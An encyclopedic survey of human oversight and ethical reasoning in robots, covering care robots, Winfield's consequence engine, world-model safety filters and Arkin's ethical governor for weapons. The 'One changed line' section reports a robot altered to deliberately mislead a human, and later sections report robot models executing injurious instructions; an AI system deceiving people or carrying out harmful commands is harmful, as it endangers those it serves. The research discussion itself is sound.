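# Human oversight and ethical simulation in robots: when a robot's own ethical reasoning can replace a human in the loop

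## Human control and ethical reasoning in robots

Human oversight of a robot means that a person approves its actions, or watches it and can stop it. Machine ethics, a research field between computer science and moral philosophy, aims to put some of that judgement into the machine, as a program that checks how the robot's options would affect people before the robot acts. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 such machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build.

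Human control and ethical reasoning matter wherever a robot can injure or wrong someone. Weapons are an obvious example. Service robots, which do non-industrial tasks for people, such as care, household work or transport, are a less obvious one. In both fields, designers must choose whether a person or a program makes the final decision, and the choice may differ between actions of the same robot.

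### A refused dose, and a person beside a vehicle

A care robot reminds an elderly resident to take a medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the dose is still untouched. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, call this the Medication Dilemma and give the robot three options. It can immediately report the lapse to an off-site care worker, who can step in, but this somewhat reduces the resident's autonomy. It can log the lapse and wait for the next dose, which respects the resident's choice but may harm their health. Or it can remind the resident again as a compromise, though if it only ever repeats the reminder, the result is the same as if it had only logged the lapse.

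Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson describe in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* how they had earlier programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, for a similar case. An overseer, typically a physician, first enters the time of the dose, the most harm that skipping it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long the patient has before losing that benefit. As time passes, the robot calculates how far it is meeting or breaching three duties: to secure the benefit, to prevent the harm, and to respect the autonomy of a competent adult. It reminds the patient once its ethical principle ranks reminding above leaving the patient alone. It e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

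The other case is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon's sensors measure features such as heat, shape or movement, and a match with a stored "target profile" sets off the strike. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, concludes in the organisation's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

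Suppose that such a weapon has a profile for an enemy armoured vehicle and finds one with a person standing beside it. The vehicle is a lawful target, but the person might be a crew member, a civilian, or a soldier who is surrendering. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands can look to a sensor much like one who is about to aim. If the person is a civilian, the law also requires someone to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage of destroying the vehicle.

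### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses, selects an action and carries it out. The three usual positions of a person relative to the loop differ in what the person can still do about a single action.

| Position | What the person can do | The refused dose | The armoured vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse the action before it happens | The robot asks a nurse whether to remind again, and waits | The weapon holds its fire until an operator selects this vehicle |
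| On the loop | Stop an action that the robot has chosen by itself | The robot starts another reminder, and a nurse who is watching can call it off | The weapon selects the vehicle, and an operator can halt the attack |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, for this action | The robot logs the lapse, and a care worker reads the log days later | The weapon strikes without a link to an operator, or too fast for one |

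Care robots can be designed to consult a person about only some requests. In one design from *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a study of robots in senior living communities, the robot asks the caregiver whenever a resident requests something outside the prescribed care, such as when a diabetic asks for candy.

The official American definitions, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), are similar, but the in-the-loop category includes some "fire and forget" guided missiles because a human operator identified the target before launch. A weapon can therefore count as having a human in the loop even if nobody can call it back after launch.

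For a person on the loop, everything depends on time. The stop button is worth something only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to stop < time until the action is irreversible.

A supervisor who needs two seconds to notice a problem, five to judge it and one to press the button can intervene in eight seconds. That is fast enough if a missed dose starts to do harm after six hours, but too slow if a weapon strikes three seconds after picking its target. A supervisor watching several machines will take longer to notice a problem. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, asks whether one operator in charge of a dozen weapons could count as exercising an appropriate level of judgement. The review uses the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that nominally have a human on the loop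 but get so little supervision that the human is effectively out of it.

Another weakness of the terms, according to *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, is that people who use them often fail to specify which loop they mean. Ramanayake and Nallur's care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week. The worker is therefore in the loop for a resident's treatment over a month, but out of it for a single dose, which is reviewed only after the fact. Naval mines raise the same difficulty. People define the acoustic signature that sets off a mine, but the mine then selects the ship. ASPI Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* reports a Dutch argument that meaningful human control can be exercised in this "wider loop". That may be right, but it stretches the meaning of "in the loop" a long way. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, observes that placing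 ourselves in or on the loop gives us a kind of assurance. Whether that assurance is justified depends on the action, the person's powers over it and the time available.

### What ethical simulation is

In ethical simulation, a robot predicts how its options would affect people and works out which are acceptable before it acts. In the narrow sense, the term means simulating consequences. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, describes such a robot in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). A simulator inside the robot, called a "consequence engine", estimates what each possible next action would lead to, and the robot then applies safety and ethical rules to the results to choose an action.

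In the broad sense, ethical simulation covers any ethical reasoning that the robot computes for itself. Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reviews the main techniques, including coded rules, mathematical constraints on what must never happen, and learning from feedback. An ethical governor, which blocks actions that break coded rules, is ethical simulation in this sense even if it predicts nothing. The Andersons' Nao falls between the two senses. It uses the physician's figures to project harm forward in time, but it has no simulated world for testing actions.

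A robot can use ethical simulation with a human in any of the three positions. Nallur describes an early medical program that derived its rules from training cases and only gave advice. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, but the nurse could ignore this advice. A naval mine, by contrast, has no ethical reasoning on board and no human in the loop.

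Calling a robot's ethical reasoning a "simulation" means only that the robot performs a computation, not that it understands what a person is or cares what happens to one. Winfield calls his own robot an "ethical zombie" because rules that he and his colleagues coded determine its choices, and it cannot justify those choices afterwards. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the robot. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. He sees no reason why ethics should need more.

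van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, worry about the effect on the people around the robot. To call a machine "moral", they argue, invites its users to believe that it may care for them, and a machine that merely avoids hurting people deserves the humbler word "safe". The refused dose shows where the line runs. A robot built only to prevent harm would have no reason ever to stop nagging. Giving weight to the resident's right to refuse goes beyond safety, though the robot that does so need not feel anything about the resident.

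### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters into them, and his scale is still the usual way to place a robot.

Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, and nearly every machine qualifies. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and Tolmeijer and colleagues' is an assembly-line robot that costs a worker a job. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically safety, built into their design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right sum or an aircraft alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. Winfield classes most robots as impact agents, but he counts robots that stop when a person walks in front of them as implicit agents. By the same reasoning, an ordinary mine is an impact agent, and one that neutralises itself after a set period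 would be an implicit agent.

Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents have these abilities, along with consciousness, intentionality and free will. Adult humans are the standard example. No machine is a full ethical agent, and Winfield sees a very large gap between explicit and full agents.

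The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is disputed. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) considered explicit ethical robots futuristic. Eight years later, Winfield described his own robot as explicit because it models the consequences of its actions and chooses among them by ethical rules. The Andersons' Nao could be called explicit too, since it weighs conflicting duties. Yet both robots choose among a handful of options in one narrow setting, which falls well short of the "variety of situations" in the definition. Moor himself allowed that the difference may be one of degree, and that an explicit agent might only act as if it had principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues also find the scheme vague because it never defines an agent, which leaves room to dispute whether an autopilot is one.

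The scale also does not measure how well a robot decides. A poor explicit agent can do more damage than a good implicit one. For example, a door that reliably stops for people is preferable to a robot that reasons badly about them.

### Judgement at design time and at run time

With ethical simulation, people still take part in the decision, but they do so earlier. In the Andersons' robot, people first judged a set of example cases. A learning program then abstracted a principle from their verdicts while the software was still being designed. The principle was that the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The designers encoded this principle and a physician supplied the figures for the medicine, so the robot only has to do the arithmetic when the patient refuses.

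Design-time oversight is the judgement people exercise when they write and test the robot's rules, and run-time oversight is the judgement they exercise while it acts. The physician's figures and a commander's decision to switch on a weapon come between these stages, but both have to be right before anyone knows what situations the robot will face.

According to the ICRC, because no human chooses the individual target, a commander activating an autonomous weapon must be sure that every strike it could make will be lawful, over the whole area and period of its use, allowing for all foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view that is possible only under strict limits, and only against targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. Tanks and warships meet this condition because they are military by nature, but people do not, because a soldier can go from lawful target to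 protected person within seconds. A commander can therefore establish in advance that the armoured vehicle is a military target, but not who will be standing next to it or what that person will be doing when the weapon strikes. At present almost all autonomous weapons also have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time.

So many things can happen in elder care that Ramanayake and Nallur doubt anyone can write a complete set of rules for it. They cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to the ethics of one locality would take nearly 200 ordered rules. A robot that learns from experience doesn't need such a rule set, but nobody can guarantee that what it learns is ethical, and its designers still have to decide what it can observe and what it is rewarded for.

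The Andersons are more hopeful. They think a principle can carry over to situations its designers never imagined, at least in a limited domain where ethicists mostly agree. They also think the machine should not decide alone where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that holding a machine back is also a choice with moral weight, since it gives up whatever good the machine would have done. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the robot's setting instead of giving it ethical reasoning. They argue that nobody minds an unpredictable Go-playing program because all it can do is play Go.

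The example of the refused dose suggests that the Andersons' optimism is justified for ordinary refusals but not for cases much beyond them. None of the physician's figures covers a patient who refuses because yesterday's dose made her sick. A nurse would ask why she refused, but the robot, as described, has no way to take her answer into account. The question for each kind of decision is whether people can settle it well enough in advance.

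### What to compare

Measuring the accuracy of a robot's ethical decisions requires a standard. Human decisions could serve as one, but humans often disagree about ethics, and Moor would put more trust in the justifications that a robot can give. Whether there is time to consult a human depends on the situation. Nallur notes that after a large accident, requiring a human to approve each ambulance's hospital and route could slow the rescue, whereas when a patient misses a dose of medicine, there is usually time to telephone somebody.

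Another consideration is whether the person or the program can recognize a situation the rules were not made for. A robot may have an excellent record on the cases its designers foresaw, yet give no sign of trouble the first time it meets an unforeseen one. For this sort of reason, Moor regards the lack of common sense as probably the most serious objection to robot ethics.

Responsibility is the hardest of the four to measure. The ICRC insists that commanders remain accountable for the lawfulness of an attack and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Moor proposes repairing or reprogramming a robot that decides badly, which corrects its later decisions but doesn't settle who is responsible for the bad one. He also distinguishes competence from the right to decide. A robot may be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she may still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. The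 same applies to her medicine until, according to the physician's figures, she is about to come to harm. People disagree about what should happen after that.

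## Simulating the consequences of an action before taking it

Winfield's consequence engine is the most literal kind of ethical simulation, since it simulates the robot's possible actions while the robot is moving. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested it on the e-puck, a small wheeled laboratory robot, in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wrote in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that, to their knowledge, only the Andersons had put ethical rules into a physical robot before that test.

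### One cycle of the consequence engine

The engine repeats the same steps twice a second.

1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and of everyone near it.
2. The engine loads this scene into a simulator, which already holds a map of the surroundings and a copy of the robot's own control program.
3. It goes through a set of possible next actions. For the e-puck, these are points on the floor to drive to.
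4. For each action, the simulator predicts where the robot and the people will go over the next ten seconds.
5. An evaluator scores the danger of each outcome, separately for the robot and for the people.
6. A layer of safety and ethical rules compares the scores and passes a weight for every action to the robot's controller, which selects one.

The controller can drive the robot without the consequence engine, which only runs alongside it as a kind of governor. Winfield stresses in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) that the engine rules out actions and does not issue commands. But there is little difference between the two when the rules leave only one action.

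Computing power limits how many actions a robot can simulate and how far ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in half a second, enough to test about 30 actions for ten seconds each. In ten seconds the robot could travel at most 1 metre, and the people in the experiment 0.7 metres, so the engine simulated movement about a metre ahead. It ran on a laptop linked by wireless because the e-puck robot's own computer was too weak.

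Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four options. The danger scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision is rated 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
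| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human, who stays out |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

The rule that turns these scores into a choice is short:

```
IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
THEN allow the actions that are safe for the robot
ELSE allow only the action that is least dangerous for the human
```

Here the human's scores differ, so the ELSE branch applies and the robot moves ahead and to the right. It breaks the ordinary rule against hitting people because every alternative is worse for the human. Without the human there, the robot would turn left or stand still.

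The rule ranks outcomes for the human and ignores harm to the robot, so, taken literally, it would send the robot into the hole to spare someone a light bump. It also treats a person whom nothing can save in the same way as a person in no danger. In both cases the person's scores are the same for every action, so the robot carries on towards its goal. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) found a case where the person could not be saved when they rebuilt the engine on a five-by-five grid to verify its choices formally. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Carrying on may be all the robot can do at that point, but a supervisor would want to know, and the rule has no output for alerting one.

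On the real e-puck, the controller used a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to the robot and danger to the others instead of the table, and took the action with the highest total. The designers therefore set the trade-off between robot and person by choosing the weights.

### One person, then two

For the experiments, Winfield and colleagues marked out a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A second e-puck played the human, which could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. The ethical robot could rescue the "human" only by getting in its way, so that the second e-puck's collision avoidance would turn it aside.

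Alone in the arena, the ethical robot avoided the hole in every run. When a second robot was added as a proxy human, the ethical robot left its path, headed the proxy off and went back to its own goal, again in every run. The team then added another proxy human at the same distance from the hole because, as Winfield recalls in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), they felt the paper needed more than a robot that simply worked. In 33 runs with two proxies, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66.

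In the 14 failures, the robot clearly had time to save one of the two proxy humans. The videos showed it setting off towards one, registering the danger to the other, turning, and losing the time it needed to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. Each cycle of the engine starts from scratch, with no record that a rescue is under way. When two rescues score almost the same, tiny differences in position decide which scores higher, and the order can flip from one half-second to the next. The same noise explains the successes, since in some runs the robot happened to detect one danger first.

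A robot that keeps switching between actions could be given a memory and made to stick to its first decision. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) dismiss this as just as bad in their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, and it would keep a robot chasing someone who had already turned away. A milder remedy is to let the robot switch only when a new action is better than its rivals by a clear margin. Vanderelst and Winfield built such a margin into their later robot. Yet Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that humanoid robots facing the same dilemma changed course in three of five trials, so the margin was either too small or the wrong kind.

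A better fix would be to simulate sequences of actions. The engine tests one action at a time and cannot represent rescuing one person and then the other, although the three double rescues show that this was sometimes possible. But the number of sequences grows very rapidly with their length.

The team could also have written a rule for choosing between the two people, but they declined because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. Their reason makes sense if one person is a child or stands closer to the edge. It makes less sense if neither person has a stronger claim to be rescued, because a coin toss would treat both alike and would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 runs, provided the robot stuck to the result until the rescue had succeeded or become hopeless.

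### The corridor

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner (2018) tested whether the engine also makes a robot safer in a crowd. An e-puck had to cross a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five other robots drove about in it, standing in for people absorbed in their phones. The team counted the e-puck as in danger whenever another robot came within 22 centimetres. They ran the test 54 times with the engine and 54 times with simple reactive avoidance, from matching starting positions.

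The share of time in danger fell from 25.2% to 2.0%, but the trip lengthened from 1.93 to 2.65 metres and took 31.6 seconds instead of 19.6. Winfield later summarised the risk as falling "to zero", which slightly overstates the result. Blum and colleagues think a person steering by remote control would need great concentration and practice to do nearly as well, but they did not test this.

The comparison somewhat overstates the engine's advantage. The reactive robot's infrared sensors reach only a few centimetres, and the team deliberately set the safety distance well beyond that, so this robot had no way to maintain it. The team's simulation of the whole experiment is more informative. In it, the engine spent just 0.35% of the time in danger, because the simulated world behaved exactly as the engine's own simulator predicted. Most of the 2% of time in danger on real robots probably comes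 from differences between the real world and the engine's simulator.

### The ethical layer and its arithmetic

Vanderelst and Winfield applied the idea to Nao, the humanoid the Andersons had used. Their "ethical layer" sits on top of the robot's ordinary controller and checks its options about once a second. It evaluates far fewer options than the e-puck's engine did, at most five: two target locations and three points along the path the human seems to be taking.

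The layer scores an outcome by how far from danger someone ends up:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance in metres between the person and the dangerous place. The constant t = 0.25 is the distance at which the score is one half, and β = 10 makes the score rise steeply around that point. The score is about 0.08 if the person ends up at the dangerous place (d = 0) and about 0.999 if they end up a metre away. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and found that other values gave similar results.

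In the 2017 version, the robot considers its own safety and any orders only if the human's score is above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres. Otherwise, it considers only the human's safety. In tests where a second Nao played the human, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders and went there when ordered to. It blocked the human's way to danger at some risk to itself, even when this meant postponing an order.

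*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) uses the same formula in its experiments, which adapt the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. A human must walk to one of two buttons without knowing which is correct. The robot knows which is correct, and it can stay still, walk to either button, or point to either one. It assumes that the human will follow its pointing.

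Suppose the buttons are 1 metre apart, the robot stands 0.7 metres from each, and the human is walking towards the wrong one. The two stop when they are half a metre apart, so the robot can block the human by reaching that button first.

| Robot's option | Human ends at | Human's score | Robot ends at | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 m | 0.08 | 0.7 m | 0.99 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0 m | 0.08 | 1 m | 0.999 |
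| Walk to the wrong button | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0 m | 0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | 1 m | 0.999 | 0.7 m | 0.99 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0 m | 0.08 | 0.7 m | 0.99 |

The ethical robot uses only the human's score, so pointing to the correct button scores highest. The layer overrides the robot's current behaviour only if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2. Here they differ by 0.92, so the robot points to the button.

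In the 2017 version, the 0.2 was instead the margin by which the best option had to beat the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield wanted to stop the robot from switching over trivial differences. Applied literally to these numbers, that rule would let the human walk to the wrong button. Pointing and blocking are both good ways to stop her, but pointing beats blocking by only 0.08, so the layer would enforce neither.

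### One changed line

The last line of the ethical robot's scoring code sets an option's value to the human's score. Vanderelst and Winfield changed that line to use the robot's score instead, and the robot became competitive. It walked to the correct button and took the reward, whatever the human was doing. If the human was heading for the same button, the robot got in her way.

Then they put a minus sign in front of the human's score. The best options in the table above now leave her at the wrong button, and the real robot did nothing. When she was heading for the correct button, it pointed her to the wrong one. The robot gained nothing by misleading her, and it could do so only because it had an accurate model of how she would respond to its advice.

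In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that governance frameworks, backed by legislation, must do so. The published version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), also titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, is much more pessimistic. A manufacturer could hide exploitative behaviour in its robots, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A user or technician could choose bad settings, so they would allow no adjustable ethics at all. The worst risk is that a hacker could turn a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encryption or a check against a secure server might help, but would not stop a determined attacker who steals the keys. Even with strong governance, they now seriously doubted that safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after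 all* (2018), Winfield admits that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The ban on adjustable settings would cause problems for care robots. The Andersons' robot cannot work without figures from a physician, and Ramanayake and Nallur want people to be able to adjust a care robot's ethics to suit the resident. Someone must therefore be able to change these values, and that person could set them wrongly.

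Leaving explicit ethical rules out of a robot would do little to reduce the risk from hacking unless the designers also left out its ability to predict harm, which would make it worse at avoiding people. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethics gives an attacker an easy target because it concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules, but they do not test this against a robot without such rules. Their robot was dangerous because it could predict what would be bad for the human. The corridor robot had no ethical rules, but it could predict collisions, and an attacker could make it seek them out by reversing the sign of its danger penalty. The case for legal control over who can alter the code is stronger, and it applies to both kinds of robot.

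### Where the predictions break

All these robots relied on external tracking systems that measured everyone's position precisely. The e-puck's hole existed only in software, and the robot's map was fixed in advance, so it could not have responded to a new hazard. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that working out other robots' positions from a camera is hard and would compete with the simulator for computing power. The success rates therefore measure how well the robots chose when they knew almost exactly where everything was.

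The conditions for predicting people were just as favourable. The e-puck's engine modelled a person as moving in a straight line at constant speed. Refreshing the simulation every half-second made up for small deviations, since the error shrinks as the robot gets closer. But the "people" were robots of the same type, and in the corridor the simulator ran the same code that controlled them. When Winfield's group gave two robots an engine each and sent them towards each other, they passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the fifth, each robot's engine predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned the same way at the same moment and then dodged from side to side, as pedestrians sometimes do.

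People also have reasons for what they do, and Winfield describes one attempt to account for this. The robot calls out "danger!" and, if the human answers "ok, understood", reclassifies her from irresponsible to responsible and lets her proceed. The test is crude, but it distinguishes someone who has not seen the hole from someone who means to go there. A resident who refuses a medicine deserves at least the same chance to respond.

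Looking further ahead does not always help, because prediction errors grow with time. Blum and colleagues also point out that a robot looking far enough ahead would find danger at the end of nearly every action and freeze. They let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. That is long enough to predict a collision, but a missed dose of medication may take hours to cause harm.

The last limit is that the ethical layer measures harm only as distance. Even losing money in the shell game counts as standing too close to the wrong button, and the layer has no way to score scalding someone or overriding her wishes. Winfield explained on Robohub that he chose consequences partly because a robot can estimate them, whereas duties and virtues are much harder to build. But estimating harm still requires a unit to measure it in. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) offers a more general format,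 in which each "moral consideration" has its own kind of worth and its own way of adding it up over uncertain futures. Utility, measured in ordinary numbers, is one such consideration. Designers can include others, but they still have to decide what each event is worth.

### Learned world models

Since 2025, researchers have begun to replace the hand-built simulator with a learned one, called a world model. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings of a robot's camera images and actions to predict what will follow an action. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. Learned simulators are attractive for robot safety because engineers don't have to write down the physics of events such as spills.

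*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) turns such a model into a safety filter. People supply examples of failure, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when the latent state z is a failure. A second network then learns a value V that, in outline, satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) }

where f(z, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as well as it can from now on. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. While V is comfortably positive the robot's normal program is in charge, and when it gets too low a second program steers the robot back to safety.

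This largely removes two of the old limits. Harm can now be anything people can label in an image, such as a spill or a toppling block, rather than just a distance. The horizon is also no longer limited to ten seconds, because V refers to its own later values and so covers the whole imagined future. The robot does most of that computation in training. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method so that a user can define a new kind of failure at run time by showing the filter an image of it. This is convenient, but it is also the sort of adjustable setting that worried Vanderelst and Winfield.

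The robot now works from its own camera, which is an improvement over external tracking, but perception errors now arise inside the model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the compression keeps. If a full cup and an empty one end up with the same latent state, the filter must either block both or allow both, so a guarantee about the latent state may not hold in the actual kitchen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a worse problem, in which a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations and lead the filter to rate a dangerous action as safe. A hand-built simulator is also wrong about things its designers left out, but they can read its code to see what those are.

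One response is to track the model's recent errors. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this by comparing the model's predictions with what the camera then showed. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of possible states the filter allows for, and it bases its safety check on the worst of them. This should make a robot cautious after a run of bad predictions, but it cannot help with the first one, which may already have harmed a person. A robot could also use such a measure of uncertainty to decide when to ask a human.

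Developers can also use world models to look for harm before they deploy a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics team (2025) used a video model to generate what a robot would do in edited scenes containing hazards. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a human hand. When the team rebuilt such scenes with real props, the real robot showed the unsafe behaviours that the video had predicted. The method is good for finding faults, but it cannot show that none remain. A model also should not be used to check a robot that was trained with it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that training exploits the model's errors, so the model would have to detect its own errors to check the robot.

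A world model alone does not make a robot safe. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen robot control models, some of them built on world models, with instructions that would injure a person directly or create a hazard such as a fire or a fall. Ten model families produced an unsafe action every time. The criterion was strict, counting any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, and the test ran offline on images, so it did not measure actual injuries. Still, the models evidently did not treat the instructions as ones to refuse. A robot must judge whether a predicted outcome is acceptable as well as predict it accurately. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise concludes that accuracy alone does not establish safety.

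*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest modern relative of the consequence engine, but restores a separate judge. A compact video model predicts the result of each candidate action, and a "Safe-Guard" trained on labelled hazards passes only those whose risk is below a threshold. On a real robot arm, the system prevented objects from toppling. If no action passes, the arm retreats. Retreating is sensible next to a glass of water, where doing nothing is safe. It would not have helped the person walking towards the hole, because a robot that stood still scored a 10 for that person.

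## Checking an action against ethical rules

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed the ethical governor, which blocks a weapon's lethal actions unless they satisfy coded rules. Their design relies on the fact that a weapon usually does no harm by holding its fire, although standing still would be a poor response to someone walking towards a hole. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

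### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the software that selects the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin's group named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe bounds. It intercepts only lethal actions, not ordinary movement. Engineers could add it to a robot that does no planning, because it needs only the proposed action, the sensor data, a set of rules and any intelligence from the military network.

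Each rule is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, an on-off switch, a description in plain English and a logical condition. The prohibition on attacking cultural property has this condition:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

If both parts are true, the attack would break the rule. Prohibitions from the laws of war are in the governor's long-term memory, and two people must authorise any change to them. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are in short-term memory, including the obligations, which state what the robot must attack.

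The rules apply to statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone", which a separate module derives from the sensor data in every cycle. For each possible target, the perception system supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. The target counts as identified only if the certainty is above a threshold that people set before the mission. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot may not fire at someone it rates as a combatant with a certainty of 0.85. Choosing the threshold is an ethical decision, because even if the certainties are accurate, 0.9 means accepting that one in ten of the targets that only just pass is not a combatant.

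The governor then tests the proposed attack in three steps.

1. If the condition of any active prohibition is true, it blocks the attack.
2. If no obligation applies, it blocks the attack.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a weapon and a release point that would cause acceptable collateral damage, and it blocks the attack if there is none.

For the second step, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that the mission's rules must require a lethal attack, not merely permit it. Somebody has therefore written down a reason for every shot, which makes it easier to trace responsibility. But the robot lacks a soldier's discretion to hold fire when shooting is permitted. It fires whenever an obligation applies and nothing forbids the attack.

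In the third step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release point from which that weapon would work, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It then checks whether the target's military necessity, graded from 1 to 5, justifies the harm from the least harmful release point. Grade 1 justifies no collateral damage, grade 2 low damage, grades 3 and 4 medium damage, and grade 5 high damage. If the harm is too great, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

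The search therefore minimises harm for only one weapon at a time. It stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable, without checking whether a weaker one would kill fewer people. The difference could be large. In the prototype, a 500-pound bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile was 20% effective and endangered civilians within 20 feet. Arkin's group invented these figures and the table of acceptable damage for the demonstration.

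If no attack passes, the robot continues its mission without firing. The governor tells the planning software and the operator which rule blocked the attack, so that either can look for another plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take the target prisoner. If the certainty was too low, the robot could manoeuvre for a better view.

In the case of the armoured vehicle with a person beside it, the governor would count the person as possible collateral damage if they were a civilian, and as someone it may not attack if they were a surrendering crew member. It could do either only if the perception system had already identified which they were.

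### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs over two zones where it was allowed to attack. The researchers set the drone's controller to fire at every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. The scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the US military made the same decision, declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

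In the other, harder scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The rules of engagement required it to attack convoys, and the targets had a military necessity of 2. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, found one that spared both, and approved a 500-pound bomb that might kill the people in the taxi. It classed this as low collateral damage. Since the bomb was acceptable, the search would have ended without trying the missiles.

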